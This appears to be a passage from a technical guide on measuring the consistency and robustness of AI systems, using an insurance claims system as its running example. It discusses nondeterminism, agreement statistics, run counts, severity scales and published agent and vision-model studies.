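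The design offers a way to deal with doubtful sentences, because many of them come in opposed pairs. For example, in one version a financial advisor will review the answer, and in the other a poker group will see it. If the advisor makes the model more cautious and the poker group makes it bolder, the content of the sentence is having an effect. If both shift its answers in the same direction, the cause may be the mere presence of an extra sentence. Six further versions add only distractors, such as "It is a Tuesday." or a paragraph about igneous rocks, to control for the effect of adding any text.

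A tester of the claims system could use the same arrangement. Distractors belong in the main stability score, since few people would argue that the day of the week should decide a claim. Sentences whose relevance is open to reasonable disagreement, such as a remark that the claimant has been a customer for twenty years, should have a separate score. The tester should ask the people responsible for the decisions to sort the sentences before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to call every flip a reasonable response to new information.

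## Running the identical case many times

Running the identical case many times without stress gives testers a baseline for judging the effect of stress. It also exposes failures that other tests miss. An error that occurs once in a hundred runs will rarely appear in a demonstration, but some customer of a busy service will encounter it every day.

### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Rounding makes a computer's total depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

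In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab attributed most of the variation between identical runs of a language model to the changing load on the server. A common explanation had been that a chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, so if the chip adds their results as they arrive, the order of addition changes from run to run. The company argued that this was not the main cause, noting in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no such additions.

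A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects how the chip's programs split long sums into blocks, which changes the order of addition. The same claim can therefore get slightly different token scores when it is processed alone than when it is processed alongside thirty other requests, and the sender has no control over those requests. According to the account that Willison quotes, the effect also occurs in services that run on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips.

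Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to rewrite the programs for the affected operations, including matrix multiplication and attention, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on this work in SGLang, its software for serving language models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without the remedy and a 100% match rate with it, at an overhead of about 34%. These are headline figures from a company that sells a code-editing model, and they count distinct texts rather than distinct decisions. In Rane's reruns, about a quarter of the texts changed, but only 1.38% of the grades did.

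If a tester sends all 100 runs of a claim at three in the morning, the results may vary less than they will for customers at noon. Runs sent in one burst also share the conditions of that moment, so they are not fully independent. Spreading the runs over several days and different hours makes the sample more like normal use.

Deterministic software makes run-to-run consistency perfect, but one different word in the claimant's letter may still flip the decision.

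### Measuring agreement between runs

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that end in the same decision. If a case has n runs and c_j of them gave decision j, it is

Σ c_j(c_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For the claim that got "pay" four times and "refuse" once, the share of pairs of runs that agree is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6, which is one minus the 40% flip rate calculated earlier. The tester then averages this share over all cases. If the runs are independent, the expected result is the probability that two new runs of the same case agree, for any number of runs from two upwards.

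High agreement may mean very little if one decision is much more common than the others. Suppose a system ignores the claims and pays at random 95% of the time. Two of its runs on a claim will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A chance-corrected coefficient such as Fleiss's kappa takes this into account. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected between runs of two different cases, then

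κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

E is the sum of the squared overall shares of each decision, here 0.905, so κ is zero. Another system that refuses the same five of 100 claims on every run also pays 95% of the time, but its κ is 1.

When the tester records only right and wrong, κ equals the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between cases. It is 1 for system A, which always makes the same mistakes, and 0 for system B, whose mistakes are random. κ can be low even for a very good system. If every case has a 0.99 probability of success, two runs agree 98% of the time, but κ is zero because the few failures are random. If every decision is the same, κ is undefined. A tester should therefore report the raw agreement alongside κ.

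Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency. They calculate (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The task score equals 2A − 1 if the true success rate p replaces p̂, where A is the probability that two runs agree on success. For system B, that gives 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36. Like any measure based on success, outcome consistency counts two different wrong decisions as agreement.

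### What goes wrong with few runs

The current formula replaced a faulty one, described in Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, that divided the sample variance of the runs by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the result from one. With K runs, the sample variance is K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio exceeded one whenever any run disagreed. The score was then negative, and the software set it to zero. In effect, the measure was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers noticed the error, according to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study.

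The corrected formula still gives too high a score on average if the aim is to predict future runs, because a few runs agree by luck more often than a long series would. Suppose p is 0.8 and the tester does five runs. The true value of (2p − 1)² is 0.36, but the average of (2p̂ − 1)² is higher by 4p(1 − p)/K. That adds 0.128 here, so the score averages 0.49. A system that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.20 instead of zero.

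Princeton HAL defends the formula as a description of the runs that took place, not of a hypothetical population of runs. That is a legitimate aim, but a buyer usually wants to know about the next run. If C is the average score from K runs per task, (K × C − 1) / (K − 1) removes the excess on average. For C = 0.488 and K = 5, it gives 0.36. This correction doesn't change the ranking of models tested with the same number of runs, but without it, a score from five runs is not comparable with one from fifty.

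Noise makes it difficult to estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed. Suppose a case succeeds on 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants pass^8. Of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, only one includes no failures, so the combinatorial estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8% from the same ten runs.

If the true success rate is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and the combinatorial estimate is correct on average. But with ten runs, the estimate is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer than eight. It is 2.2% or less in about 62% of such tests. The power formula gives less extreme values, but they average 28.7%, far above the true value.

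Neither result is precise for a single case. With eight successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.44 to 0.97, which puts pass^8 anywhere from 0.2% to 82%. The combinatorial estimate is useful when averaged over many cases because its errors tend to cancel out, but averaging does not remove the power formula's overestimate.

### How many runs are enough

If a case fails with probability f on each run, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

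| Failure rate of the case | 3 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Three runs will almost always miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time, and even 100 runs will miss it more than a third of the time.

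A test with no failures should be reported with an upper limit on the failure rate. If 100 runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%, because a rate of 2.95% would produce 100 clean runs 5% of the time. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n. To claim that a case fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The limit applies only to the case and configuration tested, and only if the runs are independent.

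### Why more runs cannot replace more cases

Each extra run of a case reduces the noise in the result for that case but provides no information about other cases. With m cases and n runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

V_b/m + V_w/(mn),

where V_b is the variation between cases and V_w the average variation within them. More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows what happens to a budget of 1,000 runs if V_b is 0.10 and V_w is 0.06.

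| Cases | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |

With ten cases, the standard error stays at about 0.1 even after a million runs of each. A tester who chose ten car claims would learn a lot about those claims but very little about how the system handles claims for burst pipes.

Running each case once is the best use of the budget if the tester only wants to estimate accuracy. Any measure of agreement needs at least two runs per case, and running 500 claims twice each would give a reasonable picture of the whole portfolio. A hundred runs per case make sense when one case matters a great deal or when the tester wants to identify cases that fail occasionally.

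The tester can also combine the two approaches by running all the claims a few times and then repeating the ones that gave split decisions. The follow-up figures should come from the new runs alone. Some of those claims were repeated only because of an unlucky split in the original runs, so including those runs would make them look less stable than they are.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

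Electronics engineers expose components to heat and vibration to reveal weaknesses sooner than ordinary use would. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater, an independent researcher, applies this idea to language models, using repeated prompts in place of months in service and sampling temperature as the adjustable stress. The prompts come from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses, and anything except a safe and coherent reply counted as a failure, including nonsense and replies that avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

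In a preliminary experiment, Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. It failed about 5.5% of the time at a temperature of 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main experiment compared four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The schedule was 100 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, with fewer at higher temperatures because failures were assumed to be more frequent there and so easier to find.

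Raising the temperature did not noticeably raise failure rates in the main experiment. The rates for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma barely changed, and the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at a temperature of 0 were nonsense, possibly because a model that always picks the top-scoring token can get stuck in a repetitive loop, which a little randomness would break. A tester should therefore not assume that a higher temperature is a harder test. At a failure rate of 3%, 20 responses have only a 46% chance of including a failure.

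Shallow evaluation does not systematically underestimate the average failure rate, although Broadwater (2026) concludes in a shorter paper on the work, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, that it "substantially underestimates operational risk". If a prompt fails 5% of the time, a single response has a 5% chance of failing, so the expected average over 90 prompts is the same with one response each as with 100. A shallow test is noisier, but its result is about as likely to be too high as too low, with some skew when failures are rare. In the preliminary experiment, the average was already above zero with one response per prompt. Broadwater writes more cautiously in the longer paper that shallow evaluation "may mischaracterize" the risk.

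Testing each prompt more times raises the chance of finding prompts that sometimes fail. For all four models, a smaller share of prompts had no failures in the deep test than in a shallow test with three responses per prompt. This would happen even if each prompt's failure rate were the same in both tests. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of showing no failures in three responses, but only a 37% chance in 100. The drop therefore does not show that the shallow test underestimated the average failure rate. The deeper test is still useful because developers can examine the failing prompts it finds.

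Another comparison seems to support the stronger claim. In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978, so they look almost equally safe. In the deep test at the same temperature, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because the shallow score gives half credit for avoiding a request without refusing it and the failure rate gives none. If the deep test's labels are scored with the same half credit, GPT-OSS-20B gets 0.924 and Gemma 0.876.

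Those figures are still far below the shallow scores. The number of responses can't explain the remaining gap, because the prompts and the temperature were the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because even if all the variation were random, the standard error of an average over 270 responses would be less than 0.02, and Gemma's gap is 0.10. Something else probably differed between the two tests, such as the grading or the way the software generated the responses. Until someone finds out what it was, the comparison is weak evidence about depth.

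How much the models differ also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful replies count, 11.4 times as often if avoiding a request without refusing it also counts, and 2.5 times as often if nonsense counts as well. Under the broadest definition, Broadwater projects about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. These forecasts assume that every query resembles the 90 test prompts, which is not true of most services.

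Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 responses per prompt and suggests that testers could stop once this happens. That may be reasonable for an average over many prompts, but it is risky for a single prompt. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of giving 20 responses without a failure, and its estimated failure rate would then appear to have settled at zero. Stopping early also saves little money here. On the paper's figures, which include grading, 50 responses to each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three responses to each. The saving would matter much more for an agent that works on each case for an hour.

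The number of prompts limits the conclusions about risk categories more than the number of responses does. Each category has five prompts, so a high failure rate for fraud might come from one prompt that the model handles badly. Repeating each prompt 100 times cannot settle whether the model handles fraud badly in general.

### Consistency in fifteen agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

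The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Users cannot set it on reasoning models, so those ran at the provider's default, which may have added variation. This weakens any comparison of consistency between reasoning models and the other models.

The study found modest outcome consistency in all the models, with no reliable improvement across both benchmarks in the newest ones. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard, the 15 agents' consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Correcting for having only five runs lowers the range to 0.44–0.84. In two runs of the same task, the least consistent agent would succeed once and fail once about 28% of the time, compared with about 8% for the most consistent agent.

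Small differences in these scores mean little, especially on τ-bench. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. If two thirds of the 26 tasks scored 1 and the rest were split evenly between 0.36 and 0.04, the standard error of the average would be about 0.08.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions agents took in each pair of runs. They measured how much the mix of action types differed, and how many insertions, deletions and replacements were needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in their order. Part of this contrast comes from the measures, because a change in the mix always changes the sequence, but a change in order doesn't affect the mix. In a claims system, the order matters if one run checks the documents before it pays and another pays first. Token and compute use also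 varied considerably, particularly on GAIA.

Calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, contrary to the usual expectation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. This is plausible, but a weak model can also look consistent because it keeps failing, which is the explanation they give for models that became more consistent on harder tasks.

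An agent that fails most tasks can still score high on outcome consistency, because the minimum possible score depends on accuracy. For an agent with an average success rate of a, the minimum is (2a − 1)². That is 0.44 for an agent that succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, and practically zero for one that succeeds on half. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. The least consistent agent succeeds on 50.3%. The paper describes its measures as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is not. A chance-corrected coefficient would be a better basis for comparing models of different ability.

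Faults in the test software can produce the same illusion. Princeton HAL found that a missing component had made the agent fail every GAIA task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. Such tasks score as perfectly consistent, even though the software caused the failures. The team also found that agents could reach the correct answers, in one case through a file in the agent's own directory and in another through copies of the benchmark online. An agent that found the answers on only some runs would look inconsistent for a reason unrelated to its reasoning. The final results come from the repaired software.

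Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability averages consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success, so it does not measure run-to-run consistency alone. The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

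The dashboard does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the study cannot show whether the pattern has continued. The audit by Huang and colleagues includes both models, and the gap between single-run success and pass^8 in its results suggests that inconsistency remains common on long tasks.

### Why newer models can be steadier on gambles and not on long tasks

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models choose more consistently between simple gambles, while the Princeton study found only small gains. The difference may come from the tasks, since a single choice leaves much less room for variation than a long series of steps. A model can settle a gamble by calculating one expected value, but an agent on GAIA may take dozens of steps, and an early difference can send it to another website and eventually to another answer. If each of 20 steps had a 99% chance of going the same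 way on a second run, the whole route would be the same only 82% of the time. The outcome may vary less than the route because agents can recover from a detour.

Progress on difficult tasks can also temporarily reduce consistency. A model that always fails a task has an outcome consistency of 1. If the next model succeeds half the time, the score for that task falls to 0, and it recovers only to 0.64 when a later model succeeds 90% of the time. As models improve, tasks they used to fail every time enter this middle range while others leave it, so average consistency may hardly change even though the models have become much more capable. Newer models have already passed through this middle range on simple gambles.

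The two studies also differ in what they measure, since one tracks the guaranteed payment at which a model switches its choice, including when the wording changes, and the other tracks whether an agent succeeds. Both results can be correct, but this explanation is untested because neither study gave the same models both kinds of task.

### Consistency across different tasks

Running one case repeatedly does not show whether a system approaches different cases in a similar way. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied this using 9,191 recorded attempts by six older agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as number of steps, average message length and the share of steps spent editing files. They trained a statistical model to predict success from these features and calculated how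 much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each attempt.

Each attempt therefore has a list of 12 feature contributions. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these lists. It is close to 1 if the same features matter in the same direction every time, and close to 0 if there is no common pattern. Banerjee and Raichura calculated it over all of an agent's attempts, and separately within tasks it had attempted at least three times.

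| Agent | Success rate | Similarity over all attempts | Similarity within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.814 | too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 0.26 | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.17 | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents behaved somewhat similarly when they repeated a task but showed almost no common pattern across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency within a task and consistency across tasks are separate properties. GPT-4o and Llama 405B had nearly the same success rate but very different scores, though Banerjee and Raichura put limited weight on this because they had only 116 attempts from GPT-4o.

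The distinction is sensible, but the measurements are hard to interpret. All the Llama agents ran in the same agent software, SWE-agent, and Banerjee and Raichura accept that this may explain the difference between open and proprietary models. When they compared the 12 features directly, without the prediction step, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 and the gap between the two groups disappeared. They take this to mean that the prediction step captures what matters about behaviour. It could equally mean that the gap depends on the prediction model, which was only moderately accurate, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one 69% of the time.

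Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the same task appear less alike (0.564) than its attempts in general (0.766). Apart from sampling error, this would be mathematically impossible if both figures covered the same tasks with the same weights, and the confidence intervals are too far apart for sampling error to be a likely cause. The within-task figure covers only 60 tasks, which were probably unrepresentative. The choice of tasks may therefore explain part of the difference between the two columns, for the Llama agents as well.

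A low score across tasks may not be a fault either, because different problems may call for different methods. For example, a claims system should examine a claim for a stolen bicycle differently from one for a flooded kitchen.

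## Raising the severity of the input step by step

Once a tester knows how much a system's decisions vary on identical runs, they can make the case harder in fixed steps. If a claims system pays a claim based on a clear scan, the tester can blur the scan a little more each time and record when the decision changes. Plotting the results against the severity level gives a degradation curve. Testing at only one level is much less useful, because a very mild stress may change nothing and a very harsh one may make every system fail.

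### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

The standard method comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two test sets based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five severity levels each, giving 75 damaged versions of every test image. ImageNet-P contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which each frame differs only slightly from the last. In one kind of sequence, the photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time.

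ImageNet-C measures how often the classifier is wrong. ImageNet-P measures how often its answer changes, whether or not the answer is right. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)].

Here xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, f gives the classifier's top label, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The sum over j runs from 2 to n, so a sequence of 31 frames gives 30 comparisons.

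This formula compares each frame with the previous one. That suits eight of the ten kinds of sequence, where each frame is a small alteration of the one before. The other two kinds add random noise to the clean image separately for each frame, so the order of the frames means nothing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean first frame. The same rule works for other systems. Five rewordings of a claimant's letter have no natural order, so the tester should compare each with the original. When a scan gets steadily blurrier, it makes sense to compare each version with either the previous one or the original.

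Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. To make the results comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels of each corruption and divide the total by that of a baseline model, the early neural network AlexNet. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. They calculate the mean flip rate in the same way, dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's for each kind of sequence and averaging the results.

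On sequences that gradually rescale the image, the classifier ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet in 23.5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives ResNet-18 a normalised figure of 66%. The larger ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58%, which means that it flipped a little over half as often as AlexNet, not that it flipped on 58% of frames. AlexNet's flip probability ranged from 4.9% for brightness to 30.1% for one kind of noise, so estimating how often decisions will change in use also requires the unnormalised figures.

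The original results showed that a model can be more accurate under stress than another but less stable. ResNet-18 had a lower mean corruption error than another classifier, VGG-19 (84.7% against 88.9%), but it flipped more often (72.8% against 66.9%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a model can be more accurate on damaged images and still lose more accuracy because of the damage. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. But when they subtracted each model's error on clean images, ResNet-50 scored 105%, so the damage added slightly more errors to its total than to AlexNet's.

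### Where newer vision models stand

In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested a range of classifiers in one framework, again with AlexNet as the baseline. The survey covers work up to 2024, so it leaves out the newest models.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Mean corruption error | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
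| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 68.0% | 48.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 86.1% | 42.9% | 19.5% |
| ViT-L/14, pre-trained on web images | 87.6% | 38.7% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L/14, with further training on ImageNet-12k | 88.0% | 35.2% | 19.9% |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4% | 28.6% | 14.5% |

ResNet-50 does better in the survey than it did in 2019, probably because the survey used a version with different training, which is also more accurate on clean images. AlexNet's flip probability averages 14% over the ten kinds of sequence, and BEiTv2-L flips about one seventh as often, so it changes its label in very roughly 2% of comparisons. That is still more than one flip for every two sequences of 31 frames.

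Of the two ViT-L/14 models, the one with further training is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images but less stable, flipping more often. Wang and colleagues also warn that models trained on web images may have seen similar corruptions during training, in which case their scores would overstate how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

More recent results suggest that severe corruption remains difficult, at least for small models. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests small vision transformers that process fewer pieces of each image to save computation. At severity 5, they classified 47% to 51% of images correctly on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. They classified 41% to 43% correctly on ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the geometry of the scene to make the corruptions more realistic.

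Among larger models, *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the image model of that name did best on ImageNet-C in its comparison. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tests a different kind of graded stress by training X-ray classifiers on data in which up to 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. With clean labels, the classifier built on DINOv3 was the best, with an AUROC (the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to an image with a condition than to one without it) of 90.3%. With 40% wrong labels, it ranked last, behind classifiers built on its predecessor, DINOv2, and on an older model pre-trained on ImageNet. A comparison on clean data alone would therefore have favoured the model that coped worst with heavy noise. However, corrupting the training labels produces a different classifier at every level, so this experiment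 does not measure whether one fixed system keeps its decisions as its inputs get worse.

### Building a severity scale

A severity scale needs a quantity the tester can set, such as the radius of a blur or the share of database queries that fail. The tester should choose the levels before seeing any results, as with the list of changes that should not matter.

Raising a setting by equal steps may not raise the difficulty equally. A little blur may leave all the text on a claim form legible, while slightly more makes the small print unreadable. To keep the steps comparable, the tester could ask several people to read the accident date at various amounts of blur, then choose levels at which the share who read it correctly falls by about the same amount each time. Their answers would also show where the scan becomes unreadable and the correct decision changes. Using a baseline model instead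 of people would cost less, but it would only measure what is difficult for that model.

The same severity level can also reduce accuracy much more under one stress than another. In *Later Is Better*, accuracy at severity 5 was 60–67% with one kind of noise and 15–17% with errors in the stored bits of the image file. An average over all stresses at severity 5 therefore depends heavily on which stresses the tester included, so each stress needs its own curve.

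*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that the order of the levels can be wrong even within a single stress. The study tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 42 kinds of damage at low, middle and high severity and seven changes with no levels, such as mirroring. It ordered the levels by how damaged the image looks. For the Qwen3-VL models on MMBench, a benchmark of visual questions, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

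| Damage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (a resizing operation) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Glass blur (as if seen through frosted glass) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Upsampling did more harm as its severity increased, but glass blur did the most harm at its mildest level. Averaged over nine models, mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening of the image lowered them by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are sensitive to glass blur because they cut the image into small patches, and the blur rearranges what is inside each patch. This may explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why stronger blur does less harm. A tester therefore cannot assume that a system that passes at high severity will also pass at low severity.

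The paper counts any case where a higher severity level reduces accuracy less than a lower one as a violation of the expected order, and argues that these violations are real because the random seeds were fixed. Fixed seeds make the result repeatable only for the same images. With 869 questions in the MMBench sample, a difference of one question is enough for a violation, and another 869 questions might reverse it. The glass blur result is more convincing because the InternVL3.5 models show the same pattern, with losses of 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points.

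Some of the changes that have no severity levels also change the correct answer. For example, mirroring a picture changes the answer to a question about which object is on the left. Part of the 6.9 points that the models lost on mirrored images may therefore come from answers that were right for the mirrored image but were marked wrong.

It also helps to test the system with the input removed. Without the images, the nine models lost an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level problems, because they could answer many of those problems from the text alone. If a claims system makes nearly the same decisions without the scan, a flat degradation curve doesn't show that it reads blurred scans well, because it may hardly be using the scan.

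When the stress is random, each level should include the damage from the level below. If 10% of the database queries fail at one level, the same queries should fail at the 20% level, along with others. With a fresh random selection, a case could become easier at the higher level because an essential query no longer failed. The tester should then repeat the whole scale with several random selections, since any one selection may leave out the essential queries.

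### Reading the decisions along the scale

Suppose a system screens claims and either refers each one to a person (R) or declines it (D). The tester submits the same claim at each level, with a clear scan at level 1 and increasingly blurred scans at levels 2 to 6.

| Decisions at levels 1 to 6 | Flips between neighbouring levels | Later levels that differ from level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R R R D R D | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
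| R R R D D D | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Suppose a system makes one of two decisions, R or D, about a scan at six levels of blur, where level 1 is the clear scan. The sequence R R R D R D is erratic, while R R R D D D changes only once, between levels 3 and 4. Comparing each level only with the clear scan would make the erratic sequence look more stable, because two of its decisions differ from the first, against three in the other sequence. Comparing only neighbouring levels would fail to distinguish R D D D D D from R R R R R D. Both change once in five steps, although the first changes at the slightest blur and the second only at the worst. Each sequence therefore needs to be compared both with the clear scan and between neighbouring levels.

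A single breaking point is easier to manage because the insurer could send any scan blurrier than level 3 to a person before the system processes it. Such a limit is less reliable if the decisions are erratic, since they might also change at an untested amount of blur between two levels.

The flip rate between neighbouring levels also depends on the number of levels. A sequence with one breaking point has a flip rate of 20% over six levels (one flip in five steps) and 9% over twelve (one in eleven), although the system has not changed. Flip rates from scales with different numbers of levels are therefore not comparable.

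One run per level cannot show whether a pattern is real. Suppose the system always refers the claim (R) at blur levels 1 to 3, but at levels 4 to 6 it chooses at random, with equal chances, between referring and declining (D). R R R D R D and R R R D D D would each occur with probability 1/8. The tester therefore has to repeat the whole scale, perhaps ten times. If the system declines at levels 4, 5 and 6 every time, the breaking point is real. A system choosing at random would decline about half the time at each of those levels. If R R R D R D comes back on every repetition, the system is consistent from run to run but responds erratically to increasing blur.

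The tester can then plot four lines against severity for a set of claims: accuracy, the share of decisions that differ from level 1, the share that differ from the level before, and the share that differ between two runs at the same level, which is the matched control. The tester should also mark the level at which the correct decision changes. If nobody can read the scan at level 6, a switch from D to R there may be sensible, but a switch from R to D is hard to defend.

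Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, classify sequences of answers in a similar way. They gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions about images, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. When a model answered correctly on the clean image but later made a mistake, they recorded a persistent loss if it stayed wrong at all higher levels and a transient loss otherwise. If R is the correct decision and D is a wrong one, R R R D D D is a persistent loss and R R R D R D a transient one. They apply the same distinction to wrong answers that become right, so a correction at only one level does not count as a lasting improvement.

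### Why a ratio of accuracies misses instability

A common summary of robustness is accuracy under stress divided by accuracy without it, and Rabanser and colleagues use ratios of this kind in their agent study. This ratio can be 1 even when the stress changes many decisions. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 claims right on clear scans. If blurring the scans makes ten of its right decisions wrong and ten of its wrong decisions right, its accuracy is still 80% and the ratio is 1, although twenty decisions have changed.

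More generally, let a be the accuracy without stress, h the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, and g the share that go from wrong to right. The ratio is

(a − h + g)/a,

which depends only on the difference between h and g. The share of cases whose correctness changes is their sum, h + g. With an accuracy of 80%, h and g could both be as high as 20%, so the ratio could be 1 even if 40% of the cases had changed.

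In real results, too, the model with the better ratio can be the one that changes its answers more often. Of the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested, Falcon2 had the best ratio, at 0.909, and mPLUG-Owl3 had the second best, at 0.894. Yet Falcon2 kept its original answer on 74% of the corrupted images, compared with 80% for mPLUG-Owl3.

Averaged over all 13 models, accuracy fell by 7.2 points because 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to right. Correctness therefore changed in 16.9% of cases. Another 7% or so of answers switched from one wrong answer to another, so about 23.8% of answers changed in total, more than three times the fall in accuracy.

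These rates are higher than a tester should expect on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues selected questions on which three small models gave varying answers under corruption. They present the results as a diagnosis of how models fail rather than an estimate of how often they fail. The selection does not affect the argument about ratios, since both measures cover the same questions.

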